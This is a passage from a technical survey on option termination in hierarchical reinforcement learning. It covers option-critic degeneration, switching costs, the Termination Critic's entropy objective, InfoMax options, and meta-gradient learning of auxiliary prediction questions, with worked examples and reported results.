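| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With a single option, all 350 training runs improved. Most of the improvement came within ten episodes of the copies separating, by which point the average had fallen to 156.1 steps. One option with exploration did about as well as eight without it, and adding options no longer helped once the agent explored.

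This is strong evidence that poor exploration limited the single option, because the two copies were identical when they separated. But the low temperature wasn't the only cause. In the continuous task with acceleration, where the temperature was 0.5, an agent with one option still took 970 of the 1,000 steps allowed. Random actions reduced this to 250, and a bonus for varied actions reduced it to 156.

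Extra options helped the unexplored agents because different options failed in different places. Liu and Jing measured this in the version with a reward of −1 per step and jumps with probability 1/2. A typical option was necrotic in about 59% of the cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells where every option was necrotic fell from 59.0% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. The expected number of steps also fell, from 959.5 with one option to 220.5 with eight.

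If the eight options had failed independently, about 1.5% of cells would have had no usable option. The measured share was 3.9%, which matches about six independent options. In the sparse-reward task, eight options were equivalent to about four independent ones.

With eight options, the policy over options chose a necrotic option in 42.7% of cells even though a better one was available. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from choosing the wrong option rather than from having no good one.

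These failures are also largely why the options stayed different from one another. With β fixed at 1, every option's policy has the same target, so well-trained options would tend to agree wherever there is a single best action. These options had stopped learning while still making different mistakes.

These experiments all used small navigation tasks. The necrosis test requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is easy to calculate for 103 cells but impossible in most large environments. The theoretical results concern only termination rules trained on the return. Liu and Jing leave open whether a rule with another objective, such as a penalty for switching, would do better. They also measured performance only on the main task, so their results don't show whether longer options would be useful for planning.

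### Other ways for options to degenerate

A set of options can also fail to do more than a single policy would if the agent runs the same option in every episode. *Discovering Temporal Structure* mentions this problem as well as single-step collapse, and lists a general solution to such problems as an open question.

Options that never stop are the opposite of single-step collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes an option that grows until it covers the whole task, which leaves the agent with one ordinary policy. Ammoura and colleagues tested an agent with a milder form of this problem, whose penalty for stopping depended on the option's duration. Its options ran for 27.3 steps on average, and it stopped them 1.55 times per episode. It needed 68.7 steps to reach the goal, compared with 26.6 for ordinary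 option-critic.

One option can also control the agent throughout a task if the agent keeps picking it again each time it stops. *Flexible Option Learning* attributes this to a rich-get-richer effect, in which an option that has had some training is more likely to be picked than one that still acts at random, and so gets more training. In Four Rooms, ordinary option-critic selected one option much more often than the others. Where the agent rarely chose an option, that option's actions didn't lead to meaningful behaviour.

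Identical options are harder to notice. If two options both walk right in the corridor, the robot can run each for several steps and switch between them regularly, even though the choice makes no difference.

Suppose a robot walks from cell 1 to the charger in cell 6 using a single option. With β = 0, the option runs for all five steps without terminating on the way. With β = 1, it terminates four times on the way, and if the robot always picks it again, the walk consists of five runs of one step each. The robot makes the same movements and never switches options in either case, so a picture of the route with a colour for each option would look the same. The experimenter therefore has to record terminations as well as the option in control.

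Now suppose the robot walks the first three steps with one option and the last two with another. This gives one termination, one switch and an average run of 2.5 steps. These numbers look good, but only comparing the two options' policies can show whether they differ.

The table lists the signs of each kind of degeneration.

| Outcome | Length of each run | Switches to another option | Share of steps | Difference between policies |
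|---|---|---|---|---|
| single-step collapse | 1 step | any number | any | any |
| options that never stop | the whole episode | none | one option per episode | any |
| one option doing everything | any | almost none | nearly all for one option | any |
| identical options | any | any number | any | close to 0 |

An agent can match more than one row. For example, the robot that keeps stopping and restarting the same option matches the rows for both single-step collapse and one option doing everything.

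*Flexible Option Learning* measures the difference between the options' policies by their information radius, which compares each option's action probabilities with the average across options and is 0 if all the options act alike. Its method trains every option in proportion to that option's chance of being in control, so options the agent seldom picks also learn. This could make the options more alike, and in Four Rooms it did when the agent applied the method at every step. Applying it only part of the time kept them more distinct. In Mountain Car, applying it more often didn't reduce the difference.

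The paper also reports how long each of two options ran in simulated robots. With an earlier version of option-critic, one option ran most of the time by the end of training. With the new method, both options ran for several steps at a time in two of the tasks, but durations still varied widely between training runs. Some runs were still degenerate, which an average over all runs can hide.

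## Switching costs and predictable end states as training targets for termination

Option-critic has no penalty for stopping, which lets noise in the value estimates push the stopping probabilities up. To counter this, Harb and colleagues penalize the agent for every stop. In The Termination Critic, Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the reward out of the termination objective and train options to end in predictable states.

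### From a cost to a margin

The argument for a switching cost comes from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's theory of decision-making with limited time and computing power. Choosing an option can take a lot of computation, for example if the agent has to consult a model of each one, while following the chosen option's policy takes little. *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that a longer option spreads the computation for one choice over more steps, but the agent can't change course if the option turns out to be bad.

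Harb and colleagues apply a switching cost η whenever an option stops, even if the agent picks the same option again. If an option continues with the same probability q in every state, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1−γ₀q), so the switching cost per step is (1−γ₀q)η. With γ₀ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one with q = 0.9.

The agent then maximises its return minus the expected discounted sum of these costs. The cost enters the termination gradient in four steps:

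1. On the next arrival, the running option stops with probability β(S₁,o), so the expected payment there is β(S₁,o)η.
2. The value on arrival was Q(s,o) − β(s,o)A(s,o). Subtracting the payment gives a new one-step equation, in which the subscript c marks values that include costs:
   Q_c(s,o) = E[ R₁ + γ₀( Q_c(S₁,o) − β(S₁,o)A_c(S₁,o) − β(S₁,o)η ) ]
3. The last two terms share the factor β(S₁,o), so they combine:
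   Q_c(s,o) = E[ R₁ + γ₀( Q_c(S₁,o) − β(S₁,o)(A_c(S₁,o) + η) ) ]
4. This is the old equation with A_c + η in place of A. The same differentiation as before therefore gives the update
   ϑ ← ϑ − α_ϑ (∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ)(A_c(s′,o) + η)

The switching cost η acts as a margin of the same form as the ξ that Bacon and colleagues added by hand. Training makes an option more likely to stop only where choosing again is better than continuing by more than η.

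This is enough to reverse the drift towards stopping. In the earlier example of two equally good options with noisy values, the advantage averaged −0.05, so any η above 0.05 makes β fall on average. But the margin offsets real differences as well as noise. If the running option really is worse by 0.04 in some state, an η of 0.06 keeps it running there.

The right size of η also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, η has to grow tenfold to keep the same stopping points. Harb and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where the same η reduced termination by different amounts in different games.

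### How far ahead the costs count

Switching costs can have their own discount, separate from γ₀, and Harb and colleagues tried two settings for it. With a discount of 0, the agent considers only the cost of stopping now. It adds η to the ordinary advantage A, and its value estimates contain only rewards. With a discount of γ₀, the value estimates also include all later switching costs, which gives the update derived above.

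Suppose options A and B both lead to a total reward of 5, there is no discounting, and η is 1. The robot is running A, which will have to stop twice more on the way, while B would run to the end without stopping. With a cost discount of 0, A's advantage is 0 and the margin raises it to 1, so training keeps A running. If the values include later costs, A is worth 3 and B is worth 5. A's advantage is then −2 and the margin raises it to −1, so training makes A more likely to stop, because switching to B now incurs one cost and avoids two later ones.

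Counting later switching costs makes the calculation more complete, but it also makes the prediction harder to learn. An agent with a poor estimate of its future stops may do better by ignoring those costs.

### Scores on four Atari games

Harb and colleagues tested both settings with a version of option-critic that learns from 16 copies of a game in parallel. They trained it for up to 80 million frames. The termination rate reached 100% without a cost and fell quickly as η increased.

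In *Amidar*, the player moves along a grid of paths and has to cover as much of it as possible while avoiding enemies. The agent trained with a switching cost was not told that intersections mattered, but it kept the same option over long stretches and ended options mostly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The table gives the final scores, with DQN for comparison.

| Agent | η | *Amidar* | *Asterix* | *Breakout* | *Hero* |
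|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, without options | – | 739.5 | 6,012 | 401 | 19,950 |
| no switching cost | 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| cost discount 0 | 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| cost discount 0 | 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| cost discount 0 | 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| cost discount γ₀ | 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| cost discount γ₀ | 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
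| cost discount γ₀ | 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| cost discount γ₀ | 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| cost discount γ₀ | 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| cost discount γ₀ | 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

With a cost discount of 0, η = 0.02 was the best of the three costs in every game. It raised the score in *Amidar* from 512 to 880 and in *Hero* from 2,625 to 20,100. These gains mostly made up for a weak baseline. Without a cost, the agent scored far below DQN in *Hero* and *Asterix*, and the best setting brought it roughly level. A3C, the method without options that the agent was modelled on, has published scores of 28,766 in *Hero* and 552 in *Breakout*, higher than any in the table for those games, though its test episodes started from different positions.

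With a cost discount of γ₀, the scores vary erratically with η. In *Hero*, the agent scored 0 with η = 0.005 and 13,835 with η = 0.01. In *Asterix*, the η values that gave the lowest and highest scores in the whole table differ by 0.015. The scores have no error ranges, so some of this may be variation between training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless cite sensitivity to η as a reason to seek a different objective.

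### A price alone makes never stopping best

Any switching cost η above 0 removes the tie between stopping and continuing, but it moves the optimum to the opposite extreme, where one option runs for the whole task. This holds if a single option can represent the best policy over single actions. That option then gets the best possible return without incurring any switching costs, and stopping would add a cost without raising the return.

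The stops at intersections in *Amidar* must then come from the limits of what each option had learned. If an option works well in one part of the maze and poorly in another, it is worth ending between the two. As training improves the options, fewer of these stops should be worth the switching cost.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) gives a reason to stop that doesn't disappear in this way. When an agent plans with an imperfect model, it makes small errors at each step of an option, and these compound until the option ends and the agent observes the environment again. The paper derives the best termination probability from the switching cost and the size of these errors. It covers errors from learning a model with limited data, and errors from an outside influence that drifts during the option and that the agent observes only when the option ends.

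A simplified calculation shows how the switching cost and the error at each step determine the best option length. Suppose each termination has a switching cost of 1, and the error at the k-th step of an option adds a penalty of 0.02k. The average penalty per step for an option of n steps is then 1/n + 0.01(n+1), which is 1.02 when n = 1, 0.21 when n = 10 and 1.02 when n = 100. The best length is ten steps, and quadrupling the switching cost would double it.

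### When switching has a real price

In a video game, η is a number the experimenter tunes. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* applies the same margin to a case where switching takes real time. The language model gpt-oss-20b has 32 specialised subnetworks, called experts, in each of its 24 layers, and uses four per layer for each token of text. If the graphics processor can't hold all the experts, it has to load them as needed. Keeping 16 experts per layer loaded instead of 32 would save about 37% of the memory.

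Here an option is a set of 16 experts that one layer may use, and stopping means loading another set. A small controller in each layer learns when to stop and which set to load. Its reward is high when the modified model's predictions stay close to the original's. The table gives the share of tokens at which a layer switched, and accuracy on 200 questions from each of three tests.

| Model | Switches | MATH | MMLU | MMMLU |
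|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 55–59% | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| η = 0.02 | about 4% | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| η = 0.03 | about 1.3% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| η = 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The first column shows how often the original model's own choices would have forced a reload. A switching cost of 0.02 removed more than nine tenths of the switches and kept about 90% of the accuracy. Raising the cost from 0.03 to 0.04 removed hardly any more switches, but accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7 points. The smaller differences are uncertain because each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points and each setting had only one training run. With only eight experts per set, accuracy on MATH dropped to 27.5% even at the lowest cost.

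An operator who knows how long a reload takes can base the switching cost η on that time, while a designer of game-playing agents has no such basis for choosing it. The termination function then marks the points where switching to a different set of experts is worth the reload time.

### A cost that changes with duration

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, avoid tuning η by computing it during training:

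η = 1/(1+n)

According to the paper's text, n grows with the time the agent has spent in the current option, so the cost of stopping an option is high at first and falls the longer the option runs.

In the pseudocode, however, n changes only when an option stops. It rises by 1 if the next option is the same as the previous one and returns to 0 if it is different. Running an option for fifty steps without stopping therefore leaves the switching cost unchanged, while stopping and restarting it five times in a row lowers the cost from 1 to 1/6. The pseudocode as printed also overwrites its record of the previous option after every choice, so the record always matches the current option and n never returns to 0. Its termination update also adds the term that the paper's gradient subtracts, so the experiments presumably used different code.

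Over ten runs per task, average rewards during training were higher than with ordinary option-critic in all four reported tasks: 415 against 329 in Cart Pole, 226 against 191 in Lunar Lander, 1,287 against 681 for a simulated four-legged robot, and 2,001 against 1,738 for a simulated running robot. The comparison doesn't include a fixed switching cost, so it doesn't show that the changing cost is better than a fixed one. Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may come to rely too heavily on one option, and suggest smoothing the changes in n.

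The formula also does not account for the scale of the rewards. In a task where the only reward is 1 at the goal, every option value lies between 0 and 1. An option's value can therefore be at most 1 below that of the alternatives, so with η = 1 every update lowers the chance of stopping.

### A cost that follows the value gap

In Ammoura and colleagues' agent, the cost depends on how much the agent would lose by switching. They fit a cost function C(s,o) to the target

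max( 0, Q(s,o) − highest value of any other option in s )

If the running option is the best one, stopping it loses the difference in value between it and the second-best option. If another option is at least as good, stopping loses nothing.

It might seem simpler to let the agent find the best costs by training C on the return minus costs, along with everything else. Ammoura and colleagues show why this fails:

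1. Hold the policies and termination functions fixed while C changes. The agent's behaviour then stays the same, and so do its rewards.
2. The objective equals those rewards minus the expected sum of β(s,o)C(s,o) over the states the agent reaches. Costs can't be negative, so the objective is highest when this sum is 0.
3. Lowering C wherever the option might stop always improves the objective. Training therefore brings the cost down to 0 there, and the agent is back to ordinary option-critic.

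A cost can influence behaviour only if the agent can't reduce it directly. The cost function therefore has its own training target, which the agent treats as a constant when it adjusts C.

The termination update uses C(s,o) + γ₀A(s,o). Suppose the policy over options is greedy, the costs match their targets and γ₀ is 1. Then A is 0 when the running option is best and otherwise equals its shortfall, while C is its lead when it is best and otherwise 0. Their sum is simply

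Q(s,o) − highest value of any other option in s

In the example of two equally good options with noisy values, this difference is 0.1 on half of the visits and −0.1 on the other half. It averages 0, so the drift towards stopping disappears without tuning. With more options, some drift remains because the best of several noisy alternatives tends to look better than the running option.

The table compares ordinary option-critic and the agent with the duration-dependent cost with Ammoura and colleagues' other agents in Four Rooms. Each result is an average over the test episodes.

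| Switching cost | Steps to the goal | Terminations | Switches to another option | Steps per run of an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.46 |
| fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.73 |
| fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.33 |
| depends on duration | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| follows the value gap | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.99 |

The agents whose options lasted longest took by far the longest paths. Their duration-dependent cost starts at 1 in a task with a maximum return of 1, which probably explains why they hardly ever terminated an option. The agents with the shortest paths used options that ran for about three steps. Average duration is therefore a poor measure of whether a switching cost has worked.

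The value-gap agent's lead of 7.5 steps over ordinary option-critic is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. Agents with a fixed switching cost did slightly worse than those with no cost, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The experiment lacks Liu and Jing's control, an agent whose options always stop after one step, which would show whether three-step options do better than no options.

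Ammoura and colleagues used a simulated pinball table to test whether a cost tied to values helps when the task changes. After 250 episodes, they moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, the value-gap agent reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost of 0.02 and 15% for the duration-dependent cost. They explain that the old options lose value when the goal moves, so the cost of leaving them falls. When they moved the obstacles instead, the value-gap agent succeeded in 100% of the first ten episodes, compared with 87% for the fixed cost and 74% for the duration-dependent cost.

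These rates vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points for the 52% figure. The switching cost also depends on the same value estimates whose errors it is meant to guard against. If the agent ranks its options wrongly, the cost penalizes leaving the wrong one, and after a change the learned cost adjusts more slowly than the values. Whether the values and the cost converge together is an open question.

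With all these costs, the agent stops an option only when the value of another option exceeds that of the current one by a threshold. The stopping points move whenever the values change, so this kind of termination is of limited use to a planner that needs to know where an option will end.

### Training options to end in one place

Harutyunyan and colleagues take the planner's need as the objective. They want each option to have a small set of end states, so that a short description covers its outcome. The measure is the entropy of the final state,

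H = −Σ_f P̄(f) log P̄(f)

where P̄(f) is the probability that the option ends in state f, averaged over the states in which the agent starts it. Entropy is 0 if the option always ends in the same state and grows as its endings spread out.

Suppose the door option always starts in cell 1 of the corridor, stops with probability 0.5 in each of cells 2 and 3, and always stops at the doorway in cell 4. It then ends in cells 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy of its end state is 1.5 bits. If it stopped only at the doorway, the entropy would be 0.

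Averaging over starting states rules out single-step collapse. An option that moves one cell right and stops has a perfectly predictable end state from any given cell. But if the agent starts it equally often in cells 1 to 5, it ends equally often in cells 2 to 6, and the entropy of its end state is about 2.3 bits.

This objective doesn't include the main task's reward. The option policies still train on that reward, as in option-critic, so the agent doesn't need a coefficient like η to weigh predictability against reward.

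### The gradient of an option model

To lower the entropy, the agent has to know how a change in β at one state affects where the option ends. Let P(f|s) be the probability that the option ends in f if it starts in s. This is an option's transition model without the discount, and here the option may also stop in the state where it starts. If β is a sigmoid and ℓ(x) is its input in state x, Theorem 1 of the paper becomes

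∂P(f|s)/∂ϑ = Σₓ P(x|s) (∂ℓ(x)/∂ϑ) ( 1(x=f) − P(f|x) )

Raising the chance of stopping in x ends some runs there that would otherwise have continued. If x is f, the option ends in f more often. If x is another state from which the option can reach f, the option ends in f less often. The effect is large if the option often ends in x.

The proof resembles that of the termination gradient:

1. Differentiating the recursive equation for P gives a Bellman equation for ∂P/∂ϑ. Its reward is the immediate effect of changing β in the current state, and its discount is 1−β.
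2. The solution adds up that immediate effect over all the states the option visits before it ends. The expected number of visits to x is P(x|s)/β(x), because each visit ends the option with probability β(x).
3. The recursive equation for P gives the immediate effect per unit of β as (1(x=f) − P(f|x))/(1−β(x)).
4. For a sigmoid, ∂β/∂ϑ divided by β(1−β) equals ∂ℓ/∂ϑ, which leaves the formula above.

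In the corridor example, P(4|1) is 0.25. The option ends in cell 2 with probability 0.5, and from cell 2 it ends at the doorway with probability 0.25. Raising ℓ(2) therefore lowers P(4|1) at a rate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

Theorem 2 applies this to the entropy. With natural logarithms, and with S as the state where the option starts,

∂H/∂ϑ = −E[ Σₓ P(x|S) (∂ℓ(x)/∂ϑ) ( a(x) + b(x,S) ) ]

a(x) = log P̄(x) − Σ_f P(f|x) log P̄(f)

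b(x,s) = 1 − Σ_f P(f|x) P(f|s)P̄(x) / ( P̄(f)P(x|s) )

The term a(x) is positive when the option ends at x more often than at the states it would reach by continuing. The term b(x,s) adjusts for states where the option often ends overall but rarely ends when it starts from s. Since the aim is low entropy, the agent raises β(x) where their sum is positive and lowers it where the sum is negative. The derivation assumes that changing β doesn't change where the agent starts each option. This isn't strictly true while the agent is learning its policy over options, but training still converged reliably in the experiments.

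The algorithm collects the states along each run of an option. For each state x, it adjusts β(x) by comparing the estimated P̄(x) with the estimate for the state where the run ended. It learns P by temporal-difference learning and P̄ as a running average. The option model serves as the critic for the stopping rule, as the value function does in option-critic.

### Which end state wins

The entropy is 0 for any single end state, so the starting values of β and the learning process determine which one results. The corridor shows how much the end state depends on them.

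| Initial β in cells 2 and 3 | Ends in cells 2, 3 and 4 | Entropy | a(x) in cells 2 and 3, in bits | Where the option ends after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.5 bits | 0.5 and 0 | cell 2 |
| 0.1 | 10%, 9%, 81% | 0.89 bits | −2.4 and −2.9 | the doorway |

The term b is 0 here because there is only one starting state. In the first row, cell 2 is already the most common end state, so training makes the option stop there every time. In the second row, most runs reach the doorway, and training removes the other end states. Both options finish with an entropy of 0, but only the second is useful for reaching the doorway.

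Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-state world where one state attracted the agent with adjustable strength. They varied that strength and the attractor's initial β, and started β at 0.5 in the other two states. The option learned to stop only in the attractor, unless the attractor's initial β was too low. A simpler objective, which raised β wherever P̄ was high, produced two stopping states. Using a and b together worked better than using either alone.

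### Four Rooms with eight goals

The larger test used Four Rooms with an image of the grid as input. The goal moved between eight locations every 20 episodes. Its location was given to the values used to choose among options, but not to the options themselves. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared their agent with Harb and colleagues' agent under a range of switching costs.

The Termination Critic's options had high stopping probabilities in small areas and low ones elsewhere, although some options had more than one such area. With a switching cost, β tended to go to 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. A constant margin makes this likely, since β keeps moving in one direction as long as A + η keeps the same sign. The Termination Critic also learned the task faster, averaged over all the settings tried for each method.

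A separate experiment tested whether predictable endings help a planner. The researchers built many sets of four options, varying the options' targets and how precise their stopping points were. They added the single actions to each set and measured the average value of the plan over ten sweeps, for every possible goal. Sets with lower entropy in where the options stopped generally led to faster planning. The Termination Critic's learned options did about as well as the more precise hand-built options with random target cells. Options learned with a switching cost were only slightly better than single actions alone.

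This supports predictability as a goal for planning, since even options aimed at arbitrary cells helped if they stopped there reliably. It also fits an objective that doesn't favor any particular location, because the learned options were no better than options with random targets. The strength of the evidence is less certain, because Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) report in *Diverse Exploration via Infomax Options* that they couldn't reliably reproduce the Termination Critic's results with their own implementation.

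### Two cases the entropy misses

An option that never stops also gets the lowest possible score. If β is 0 everywhere, P̄(f) is 0 for every f, so every term of the entropy formula is 0. This score is meaningless because the option has no final state to predict. Harutyunyan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, from every state, the option's policy can reach some state where β is above 0. Their agents didn't learn this solution during training, but how to guarantee the assumption in general while options are being learned remains an open problem.

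The objective also scores each option separately. Four options that all end in the same corner each have an entropy of 0, but a planner can use them only to reach that corner. Some variety did emerge in the Four Rooms experiment, where the agent chose different options for different goals. To encourage variety directly, Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest maximising the mutual information between the option and its final state, which is high if each option's end is predictable but different options end in different places.

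### Ends that identify the option

Kanagawa and Kaneko developed a version of this idea, the InfoMax Option Critic, as a way to explore. Its objective is the mutual information for a given starting state:

I = H(final state | start) − H(final state | start, option)

The first term is large if the options together reach many end states from the same start, and the second is small if each option's end state is predictable.

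Estimating probabilities over all possible end states is hard in a large world. Kanagawa and Kaneko therefore rewrite the gradient in terms of p(o|s,x), the probability that option o was running, given that it started in s and ended in x. A network can learn this as an ordinary classification problem with one class per option. For a state x on the way from s to an actual end f, the update is proportional to

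β(x) ( log p(o|s,x) − log p(o|s,f) )

The option becomes more likely to stop in x if ending there would have identified it better than ending in f did.

However, this version loses the protection against single-step collapse because it fixes the starting state. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor, and one option walks left while another walks right. If both stop after one step, the robot is in cell 2 or cell 4, and its position identifies the option with certainty, so longer runs can't improve on that. The Termination Critic penalises such options because their end states differ from one start to the next, but the conditional objective doesn't compare end states across starts. Kanagawa and Kaneko chose the conditional objective because it is easier to optimise. They also add a bonus for keeping β away from 0 and 1, regardless of which values the objective favours.

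The first test was a version of Four Rooms with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant one worth 2. To get the larger reward, the agent has to change direction near a smaller one. The InfoMax agent found the distant goal in most of ten runs, ordinary option-critic found it occasionally, and an agent without options never did. An option-critic agent with all the same improvements except the termination objective also found it only occasionally, so the objective itself made a difference. In the best run of each method, the InfoMax options stopped in clearly different parts of the grid, whereas one of the ordinary option-critic's options never stopped.

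In a continuous version of the task, the InfoMax agent found the best goal in four of five runs. In a third task, the agent pushes a ball into one of four goals that change places every million steps. The InfoMax agent and the improved option-critic agent did equally well there, and both adapted better than the unimproved methods. Most of that gain seems to come from a more optimistic estimate of the rewards after an option ends, which helped in all three tasks.

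In the continuous Four Rooms task, agents trained with this method ended up performing about equally well with two, four or six options, but much worse with eight.

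## Letting the agent learn its own questions and subgoals

Option-critic and its successors train an option's termination function together with its policy, as part of the agent's behaviour. An agent can also divide the learning between two learners. One learns the prediction or policy defined by a given continuation or termination function, and the other adjusts that function according to how useful the result was. The function acts as a specification for the first learner, which can't change it.

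### An inner and an outer learner

The usual method is meta-gradient learning. Let θ be the weights with which the agent predicts and acts, and η the parameters of the question, such as the value of γ(s) in each state. Training repeats these steps:

1. The inner learner updates θ one or more times with η fixed. The updates depend on η, because γ(s) is part of the prediction target.
2. The outer learner measures a loss m with the updated weights θ′, usually the agent's loss on its main task.
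3. It calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ′, and through θ′ the loss:
   ∂m/∂η = (∂m/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)
4. It moves η a small step in the direction that lowers m.

Computing the second factor in step 3 requires differentiating through a learning update. For example, a temporal-difference update with step size α changes a single estimate V(s) to V(s) + α(c + γ(s′)V(s′) − V(s)), whose derivative with respect to γ(s′) is αV(s′).

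Suppose the robot in the corridor is learning a prediction with cumulant 1, and its main task goes best when the estimate for cell 3 is 1, the number of steps to the doorway. Initially, V(3) = 1, V(4) = 2, γ(4) = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The inner target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so V(3) rises to 1.5. If the outer loss is (V(3) − 1)², its slope at 1.5 is 1. The derivative of the new estimate with respect to γ(4) is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the meta-gradient is also 1, and an outer step size of 0.1 lowers γ(4) to 0.4. Repeating this from the same estimates would lower γ(4) by a fifth each time, so it would approach 0 and the prediction would come to end at the doorway.

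One inner update is often too few. If the main task used the estimate for cell 1 instead, γ(4) would affect the estimate for cell 3 in the first sweep, cell 2 in the second and cell 1 only in the third. An outer learner that looked one update ahead would find a gradient of 0. Looking further ahead requires storing a copy of the weights for every inner update.

### Scoring a question by the accuracy of its answer

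If the outer learner is scored on accuracy, it can remove the error by making the question trivial. The advantage of accuracy is that the agent can measure it without having a main task.

In the corridor with cumulant 1, setting γ(s) to 0 everywhere ends every prediction after one step, so the answer is 1 in every cell. The robot can learn this answer with a single weight and without error, but it contains no information about distance. The earlier prediction of the steps to the doorway is 3, 2 and 1 in cells 1 to 3.

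If moves always succeed, the robot can eventually answer both questions without error, but if they sometimes fail, its answer to the trivial question will always be more accurate. Suppose each move right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The walk from cell 1 to the doorway then takes 6 steps on average, with a variance of 6. Even the correct estimate therefore has a mean squared error of 6 against the times the robot observes, while the answer to the trivial question still has an error of 0.

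In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue that accuracy can mislead even when the question is fixed. In their first example, a signal switches between 0 and 1, and the prediction is its discounted sum with γ = 0.3. One estimator rises shortly before the signal does. Another repeats the signal's last value, so it always reacts too late, yet its measured error is lower. If the signal were a collision, only the first estimator could help an agent avoid it.

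In their second example, an agent in a walled pen in Minecraft predicts whether it would touch something if it reached forward. One version learns from features of the camera image, while the other has a single feature that is always on, so its prediction can rise only after the agent has touched a wall. The researchers measured error with RUPEE, a running estimate of how much a prediction can still improve given its features. Over 250,000 steps, the single-feature version accumulated less error.

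The agent then used each touch prediction as the cumulant for two more predictions, one of whether it would touch a wall after turning left and one of whether it would after turning right. The errors of these new predictions differed only slightly between the two versions, but the predictions differed a great deal. When they were built from the single-feature version, the agent predicted a wall on its right before it had made the turn that put one there.

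The single-feature prediction is wrong whenever the agent stands at a wall it hasn't yet touched. RUPEE doesn't reveal these errors because one constant feature leaves little room for improvement. Comparing the prediction with the true values would reveal them, so a defender of accuracy could argue that the measurements are at fault. But the agent can't make this comparison because, as Kearney and colleagues acknowledge, it can't observe the true values. It could give more weight to errors just before a collision, as White's interest function allows, but somebody would have to know in advance that those moments matter.

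The reply applies when comparing two answers to the same question. It doesn't help an agent choose between questions, because the answer to the trivial corridor question is exactly right.

Accuracy may still be necessary for knowledge. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) suggests that knowledge may just be prediction. For example, knowing that my keys are in my pocket would mean predicting that I will feel them if I reach in. On this view, an inaccurate prediction is a false belief, though accurate predictions can also be worthless. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) says it is largely unknown how to choose what to predict without a designer.

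Kearney and colleagues propose judging a prediction by the relevance of its features. They measure relevance as |w|/α, where w is a feature's weight and α is that weight's own step size, which the agent also learns. The measure is high when a weight is large and has stopped changing much. In Minecraft, it separated the useful touch prediction from the useless one, and also separated the predictions built on each. But it measures how well the features suit a given question. A constant feature suits the trivial corridor question perfectly, so the measure gives no reason to reject that question.

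### Questions scored by the main task

Another way to avoid trivial questions is to score them by how much learning to answer them helps with something else. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) does this for GVFs that serve as auxiliary tasks. The agent learns to answer these questions alongside its main task but doesn't use the answers to act. Learning them trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into features for the main task.

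A separate question network produces the cumulants and the discounts. It takes the next few observations as input, but waiting for them doesn't delay the agent's actions because only training uses the network. The policy in every question is the agent's current main-task policy. The outer learner adds up the main-task losses over all the inner updates, which favours questions that help the agent learn both quickly and well.

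In the strictest test, the main task's updates didn't train the encoder. The agent still learned optimal policies in two small navigation tasks, and in three Atari games it reached scores comparable to those of IMPALA, an established actor-critic agent. Predicting the next reward or answering random questions from an untrained question network gave notably worse policies in the navigation tasks. In Atari, the hand-designed auxiliary tasks led to almost no learning. Training the encoder directly on the main task was still faster than any of these methods.

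Veeriah and colleagues also varied the number of inner updates in one of the navigation tasks. With one or two updates, the agent learned nothing useful. Performance generally improved up to 25 updates and was worse at 50, perhaps because the gradient became noisier. The number of questions also mattered, since two were too few for a good representation and 128 slowed learning.

In ordinary use, both the main task and the questions train the encoder. The researchers tested this on 57 Atari games. They looked closely at the ten games where pixel control, a hand-designed task of controlling changes in the image, had helped most. Learned questions brought large gains over IMPALA in six of the ten, small gains in two and losses in two.

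The agent learned its discounts only in the Atari experiments. In the navigation tasks, it learned only the cumulants and used a hand-tuned discount. The main experiments don't compare learned discounts with fixed ones, so they don't show how much a learned continuation function contributed.

Later methods mostly did not learn the continuation function. In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) learn one cumulant for each object that a network detects in the image, and reuse the main task's discount for every prediction. They add a separate loss for detecting objects because they find the main-task loss doesn't capture objects efficiently. Their agent also uses these predictions as inputs when choosing actions.

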